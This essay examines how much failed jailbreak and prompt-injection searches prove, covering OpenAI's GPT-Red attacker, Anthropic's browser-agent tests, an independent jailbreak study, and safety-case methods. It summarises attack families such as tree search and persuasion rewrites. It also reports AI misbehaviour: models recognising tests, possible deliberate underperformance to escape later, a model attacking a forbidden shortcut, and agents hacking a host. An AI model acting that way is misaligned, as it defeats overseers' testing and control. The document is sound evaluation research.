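OpenAI's account of GPT-Red is mainly about repairing weaknesses. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the attacker, by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which attacker and defenders improve together. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defending models earned one for resisting an attack while still completing their original task. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5.

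OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, so it is closer to a jailbreak than to an instruction hidden in an email. An early version of GPT-Red had also discovered a new class of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol.

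These figures are good evidence that the training worked against the attacks it was meant to stop. They are much weaker evidence that it works against new attacks, because GPT-Red was not trained further after Sol's last update. Samvelyan and colleagues found a gap between resistance to old and new attacks by running a new search on their retrained model. The comparable experiment here would be to resume GPT-Red's training against the finished Sol and report the results.

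OpenAI has evidence that GPT-Red is a capable attacker. In a replica of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, although OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts either side made. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

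GPT-Red therefore has high detection power on models that have never trained against it, but probably less on Sol.

For Astra, OpenAI addressed part of this problem by keeping some attackers out of training. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The attackers in its conversational test were also new to Astra, and quite different from those used in training. OpenAI counts the model as successful over n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. Astra's improvement on this test is better evidence of general robustness than its near-perfect score against GPT-Red.

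The fixed set has a different weakness. Its prompts came from attackers trying to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to do badly on it, as OpenAI points out. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If those tests use prompts collected in the same way, some of the gap comes from how the prompts were chosen. A new search against each model, with the same attacker and budget, would show how much of it.

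OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists two further checks. OpenAI replays jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which shows whether earlier fixes still work. It also ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers "to validate our improvements". Testing a fix requires new rounds against the finished model, but the overview gives no budget or success rate for them.

### Claiming that a product is safe to release

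Anthropic's main claim about jailbreaks is that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Opus 5 or Fable 5, another of its models. It does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. A critical jailbreak would be severe on all four. The claim would still be true if there were a jailbreak that unlocked only one dangerous task, or one that took an expert a month to find.

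The evidence comes partly from three outside companies. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours testing the safeguards and completed one of the example tasks, using prompts specific to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and found nothing that worked, and its automated attacker has also found nothing. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and completed none of the tasks.

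Anthropic says that it gave all three companies the same example tasks. If so, the Trajectory Labs result shows that both automated attackers missed at least one weakness that people could find in about 100 hours. This is a single case, but it is a direct check on the automated searches. Even if an attacker is no better than Gray Swan's, 150 independent failures on a task are consistent with a success rate of up to 2% per attempt.

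Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. It expects the results to apply to the final model because the safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots. This assumption is reasonable for classifiers outside the model, but less so for the model's own refusals, which further training can change.

The result for browser agents drew the most attention. With auto mode on, no injection succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than the test supports. An earlier report, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, had described a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

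If each scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 129 are consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and this limit applies only to attacks like those tested. The zero also mostly reflects the effect of auto mode. Mythos 5 scored zero with auto mode on too, although at least one attack worked in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards. The test cannot show that either model is robust, because a model that often follows injections got the same score as one that seldom does.

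It is unclear how hard anyone tried to beat auto mode itself. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive, but it describes environments that already contain the attacks and doesn't state whether the red teamers could see what auto mode had blocked. The experiment with MELON showed that telling an attacker how a defence works can raise the attack's success rate considerably.

The card also gives no result for customers who run Claude Cowork, the product in the test, without auto mode. These customers still have the probes, but Anthropic compared the bare model, against which 3.70% of attempts succeeded, only with its strongest protection. The card therefore doesn't show where between zero and 3.70% the success rate falls for customers with probes alone.

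A failed search on one product is weak evidence about another. VentureBeat reported from an earlier system card that 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them. A claim that a model is safe to release therefore needs a separate search for each way the model can be used.

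OpenAI's claim for Astra is mostly comparative: it is "significantly more robust than its predecessors". The tests support this better than they would support an absolute claim of safety. An alignment test elsewhere in the card offered models a forbidden shortcut during very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warnings that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to a failed search for jailbreaks.

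Both companies supplement these searches with monitoring and other layers of protection. A failed search can be a useful part of the case for releasing a system protected this way.

### An independent study of three Anthropic models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later point release Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The requests covered ten categories, including cybersecurity, child safety, bias and medical advice. The attacker could see only the models' replies, as any paying customer would.

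The attacks came from four families: the tree search TAP, the revision loop PAIR, the persuasion method PAP, and H4RM3L, which applies fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks.

During each search, a scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, then rated every flagged reply, and Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated it harmful. By that standard, the attacks produced 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1.

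These totals are not directly comparable, because Franco ran only TAP and PAP against Fable 5.1. Franco gave up on PAIR for that model because of the cost and never tried H4RM3L. A software fault also stopped the PAIR attack on Fable 5 about halfway through. The percentages below cover only TAP and PAP, which Franco ran against all three models with the same requests.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
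|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both, at least four of five judges | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both, at least one judge | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both, all five judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models regardless of how many judges had to agree that a reply was harmful. Opus 4.8 did worst when one or two judges were enough, and Fable 5.1 did worst when three or more were needed. The judges differed widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20.0% of the flagged replies harmful, and GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful.

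H4RM3L's old disguises succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A tester who had used only H4RM3L could have reported a failed search on both models, even though tree search succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search (TAP) came from not answering. It replied to 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 9.74% of the time on Fable 5, 10.13% on Opus 4.8 and 12.07% on Fable 5.1. The advantage still counts, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply. Under PAP, the models differed just as much when they answered, with success rates of 0.69% on Fable 5, 3.07% on Opus 4.8 and 9.50% on Fable 5.1.

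The most serious flaw is that the attacker model changed between rounds. One version of Alibaba's Qwen attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally for every family, whereas the rise was far larger for PAP than for TAP. That isn't certain. PAP depends entirely on the attacker's first draft, while TAP can recover from a poor one by searching, so a better writer might help PAP more. (Franco also gives the gap between the two Fable models under TAP, among answered attempts, as exactly zero, which contradicts the 9.74% and 12.07% in the study's own table.)

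A second, stronger argument is that the success rate on child-safety requests under TAP fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a better attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. Franco considers the direction of the overall change defensible but its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done so.

The scorer also changed. For TAP on Fable 5.1, the attacker model rated its own attempts, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of those flagged, compared with 59.9% for TAP on Fable 5. The attacker model may have flagged only clear successes and missed others. The panel did not review replies that the scorer had not flagged, so all of the success rates are lower bounds on what the judges would have confirmed.

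No one has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. Reviewers who read only the first lines would have recorded those replies as failed attacks.

The study did not model production safeguards such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring, so its rates may be higher than a real attacker would achieve. Its categories also vary widely in danger, and the count of 1,282 weights bad medical advice the same as help with malware. Franco's conclusion that these models are "reliably breakable" is fair if it means a determined attacker can usually get some forbidden reply, but most individual attempts failed.

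The results don't contradict Anthropic's claims. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and many attacks that each work on a single request would not amount to one. In cybersecurity, the subject of Anthropic's jailbreak tests, Franco's attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8 but only 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often on requests about psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. The lack of a reported critical jailbreak therefore did not mean that the model was hard to jailbreak in general.

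### When a new version comes out

On Franco's figures, the success rate for TAP and PAP together tripled, from 2.72% on Fable 5 to 8.19% on Fable 5.1. A test of persuasion alone would have found 33 harmful replies in 7,826 attempts on the old version and 597 on the new one. A business that had tested Fable 5 might reasonably have skipped testing Fable 5.1, since a point release sounds like a small change. But even if the newer attacker accounts for part of the rise, the Fable 5 result was no longer a safe guide to Fable 5.1. A single retest score would not have been enough either, because child safety improved under tree search while most other categories got worse.

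Anthropic's figures don't improve steadily either. In the browser test without safeguards, injections succeeded in 0.93% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.70% on the later Opus 5. In coding, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in February, but by July Shade had broken the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. The model may have become weaker or the attacker stronger, and the published figures don't show which. To find out, Anthropic would have to run July's attacker against Opus 4.6.

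## How safety cases use failed searches

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. A system card lists test results and leaves readers to work out what they imply about the risk of releasing the model, whereas a safety case includes that reasoning.

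The writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until each is small enough to support with evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot won't help a novice cause a disaster. That claim is true if the chatbot could help in only one way, the safeguards block that way, and the developer keeps the safeguards running. To show that the safeguards block it, the developer needs further claims about how it tested them. Developers usually cite a failed search here, as evidence that the safeguards are hard to get past.

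### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out such an argument for an imaginary developer. The top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on a harmful project. The assistant could give them real help without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is incapable of harm and must show that getting past the safeguards takes too much effort.

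The developer measures that effort in four steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the project.
2. Human testers try to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards).
3. The developer plots, for each tester, the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Testers keep their accounts when a real user would have lost one, but the developer adds the time a real user would need to get a new one.
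4. The developer combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

A second model turns the trend into an estimate of risk. Let p_pre(t) be the probability that a novice succeeds after t hours with the unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) the same probability with the protected one. If the novice makes Q requests per hour, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra hours, then

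$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

The novice makes the same progress but takes E(r) hours longer. If a novice has a 5% chance of success after 40 hours with the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes 200 hours, the novice reaches a 5% chance after 240 hours.

Most people would give up before then, so the model also needs f(t), the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend. With a attempts per year and damage D per success, the expected yearly damage is

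$$R_{\text{post}} = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

The developer subtracts the damage expected if the assistant did not exist and compares the difference with the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Their formula for the baseline damage contains p_pre, apparently a misprint.

### When the testers fulfil nothing

Clymer and colleagues do not work through a case in which every tester spends t hours and fulfils no requests. Every curve would then be a flat line at zero, and the developer would know only that an attack would take these testers more than t hours with their methods and access. Statisticians call such a measurement censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. The risk estimate depends on what happens after t hours, where there are no data.

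Suppose ten testers search for 200 hours each and find nothing, and suppose twenty novices a year attempt the project. Of these novices, 60% give up after 150 hours, 30% after 500 and 10% after 1,500. A novice who gets 100 hours of unrestricted help has a 10% chance of success, and one who gets none has practically no chance. Without safeguards, the expected number of successes would be two a year. The developer will release the assistant only if the safeguards bring that number below 0.1.

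Here are two assumptions about how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak:

- A novice needs just over 200 hours to find it. Anyone willing to spend a little more than 300 hours then gets the full 100 hours of help. That is eight novices a year and 0.8 expected successes, so the developer should not release the assistant.
- A novice needs 2,000 hours to find it. Nobody persists that long, the expected number of successes is close to zero, and the developer can release the assistant.

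Both assumptions fit the test results equally well. Extending the flat curves as a flat trend amounts to choosing the second one.

A less extreme assumption is that testers and novices all find jailbreaks at the same constant rate per hour. By the rule of three, 2,000 failed hours are consistent with a rate of up to 0.15% per hour, which gives about 0.5 expected successes a year, still five times the limit. To get below 0.1, the testers would need about 16,000 hours without a success, or 1,600 each, more than the most patient novice would spend.

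A safety case can sometimes rely on a failed search without extrapolating from it. Clymer and colleagues point out that experts may be able to judge that jailbreaking the assistant would take more time than its answers would save. If the assistant saves a novice at most 100 hours, and skilled testers have searched for far longer than that without success, the shape of the curve after t hardly matters.

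### Replacing the human testers with a program

The curves measure human effort. If an evolutionary search makes 2,000 attempts in an afternoon, the developer must decide how many hours of a novice's work they equal before plotting them. This is the ratio k, with hours in place of attempts. The example also relies on four supporting claims about the test, and each needs different evidence when a program carries out the attacks.

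One claim is that the requests represent what attackers would ask for. In the example, experts write the list of requests, and the developer hides the list from the team that builds the safeguards. Rainbow Teaming generates its own requests, so the developer would have to give such a program each listed request as a goal.

The scorer would also have to change. Human testers in the example may rephrase a request, split it into harmless-looking parts, and submit an answer pieced together from any number of replies. A scorer that rates one reply at a time would miss such an answer.

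When attackers could cause the same harm in many ways, no list will cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task on which the assistant should be especially easy to jailbreak, such as one that closely resembles legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with the others. But the developer needs evidence or expert judgement to show that the chosen task is the easiest.

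The developer also claims that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment. In the example, it repairs known jailbreaks every 24 hours after release. During the test, it repairs them after 24 hours or once a tester has fulfilled three requests, whichever comes first. This change makes the test harder for the testers, although Clymer and colleagues call it conservative. The change is fair only if real attackers would gain nothing from more than three answers a day, as the experts in the example believe.

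Monitoring for suspicious accounts may easily catch a program that sends thousands of similar prompts, yet miss a person who sends ten a day. If an automated search fails because monitoring detected its high volume of prompts, the failure is weak evidence that a patient attacker would also fail. The developer can exempt the program's accounts from bans and separately estimate how much bans would hinder an attacker, as the example does for people.

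Clymer and colleagues also rule out training the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through routine repairs, so that the safeguards don't become specialised against those testers. This rule is harder to follow with an automated search, because the attacks it produces are useful training data, as GPT-Red's attacks were for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that trains on these attacks needs a different attacker for the safety case.

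The developer in the example also claims that its testers are more competent than the attackers. To support this claim, it hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success, gives them no shares in the company, and drops those who do much worse than the others. Automated red-teaming avoids the problem of testers who own shares or get bored, but the people who run the program choose its attacker model, its settings and when it stops, and they may have reasons to want the search to fail.

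A program may not be more competent than a novice. A novice with nearly $30,000 could rent a capable model, run a published attack program and then add their own ideas, so the program's performance is closer to the least such a novice could achieve than to the most. Novices can also copy jailbreaks that experts post online, so the testers in the example are allowed to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. An automated search would need such attacks added to its library regularly. To test whether the program is more competent than novices, the developer could give both the same requests on an older model and compare their curves.

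The last claim is that the assistant behaves the same way in the test as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and that models at the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. By 2026, some frontier models could recognise tests and behave differently in them. Evolved prompts may be especially easy to recognise because they can look unlike anything a real user would write. If the target refuses a prompt because it has recognised a test, the search makes the target look safer than it is.

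A developer that is 90% sure of each of these four claims can be only about 66% sure that all four are true, if its doubts about them are independent.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for developers: stating what the safeguards must achieve, listing the safeguards, gathering evidence that they work, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Acceptable evidence includes automated robustness tests, red-teaming exercises, and tests on existing datasets. The institute also recommends that outside parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

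The requirements in the first step are especially useful when a search fails, because the institute encourages developers to include the attackers they have in mind and their assumptions. If a developer writes down before the search which attackers count and what those attackers must not achieve, it can't easily narrow the claim afterwards to fit the result.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call it naive to make the usual argument that if the developer can't cause harm with a model, outsiders can't either, partly because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer. They propose giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds for blocking requests, which make the system easier to attack.

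If a search fails even against loosened safeguards, the same search should do no better against the real ones. But the failure doesn't show how much extra effort by a real attacker the loosening makes up for. A red team that faces a classifier at half its normal sensitivity may or may not match a thousand people who face it at full sensitivity. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The curves and risk model of Clymer and colleagues are one attempt to relate the two.

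Google DeepMind also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. With an automated search, the two teams can still share blind spots if they use the same attacker model.

Even a well-equipped, independent red team can establish only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave. Researchers can raise that bound by giving the model more tools, removing its refusals or making small changes to its weights, but these methods don't yet let them set an upper bound with confidence.

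The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice helps them comply. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with a California law. A safety case needs separate evidence of a search's detection power, because documenting the search does not establish it.

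In September 2026, OpenAI set out guidelines for a different kind of safety case in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI presents the guidelines as lessons from its own experience, not as a way to comply with the European code. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

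According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend red teaming the sandboxes that confine a model during training "to find and close any gaps". They don't rely on failed searches, and they also call for live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover training but not deployment.

The attackers in these tests are snapshots of models in training. The developer is worried about what the model itself might do, so the tester is about as capable as the attacker of concern. If a snapshot really tries to get out of the sandbox and fails, that is fairly good evidence that this particular snapshot can't escape. But a model that meant to escape later might deliberately do badly in the test. The guidelines partly address this by asking developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and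 to set thresholds for blocking them.

### Finding and repairing attacks after release

A developer can reply that its safety case holds even if the search missed some attacks, as long as the developer can catch them and repair its safeguards in time. The developer in the example keeps testing after release, pays bounties for jailbreaks and retrains its safeguards every day. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues favour continuous testing partly because extrapolating between occasional tests is difficult.

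To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to turn the assistant's answers into harm. So the failed search, together with the other safeguards, has to show that the developer will learn of a jailbreak and respond within those three months, not that jailbreaks are out of reach.

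This claim is more modest, but it needs evidence about how quickly the developer would notice the rising risk. The month for repairs begins when the developer notices it, not when someone first uses the jailbreak. If repairs take the whole month, the developer has only two months to notice.

In the example, the developer learns of jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and people who claim a bounty. It may not learn of a jailbreak that fools the classifiers and is kept secret by its finder. Suppose monitoring has an independent 2% chance of catching each request. A novice who makes three requests a day then has about an 87% chance of being caught within 100 requests, or roughly a month. But if monitoring misses every request that uses this kind of jailbreak, the chance stays at zero. The developer can estimate these probabilities by having testers secretly use known jailbreaks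 and recording how long detection takes.

An unclaimed bounty is also a failed search, and its value as evidence depends on who took part and what they could gain elsewhere. An expert who can sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty has little reason to report it, so the developer in the example also buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them.

The developer also has to show that repairs work on more than the exact prompts it has seen. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of a jailbreak that testers have found and giving them to different testers to see how well rapid repair stops them. If the search found no jailbreaks, there is nothing to vary. The developer could instead weaken one safeguard until an attack succeeds, or test the repair process on jailbreaks from older models. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills before release, which would show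 whether staff can respond within a month.

Rapid repair does not help if a jailbreak lets someone cause a disaster within days, or with only a few answers, and the developer needs a month to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also limit their example to an assistant that the developer runs on its own servers, where it can make repairs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The failures were unwanted actions by the model, not jailbreaks, and only a limited group was using it. A secret jailbreak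 of a public product could be much harder to notice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection to depend less on any one. The company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone after its agents hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. But several layers are much safer than one only if they fail in different circumstances. Suppose a search before release misses 30% of serious jailbreaks and monitoring after release also misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 9% get past both. If the developer trained the monitor on attacks from the same search, both may miss the same jailbreaks, and the figure could be as high as 30%. To estimate the overlap, the developer could collect attacks that the search missed, for example from human testers or bounty claims, and measure how many the monitor catches.
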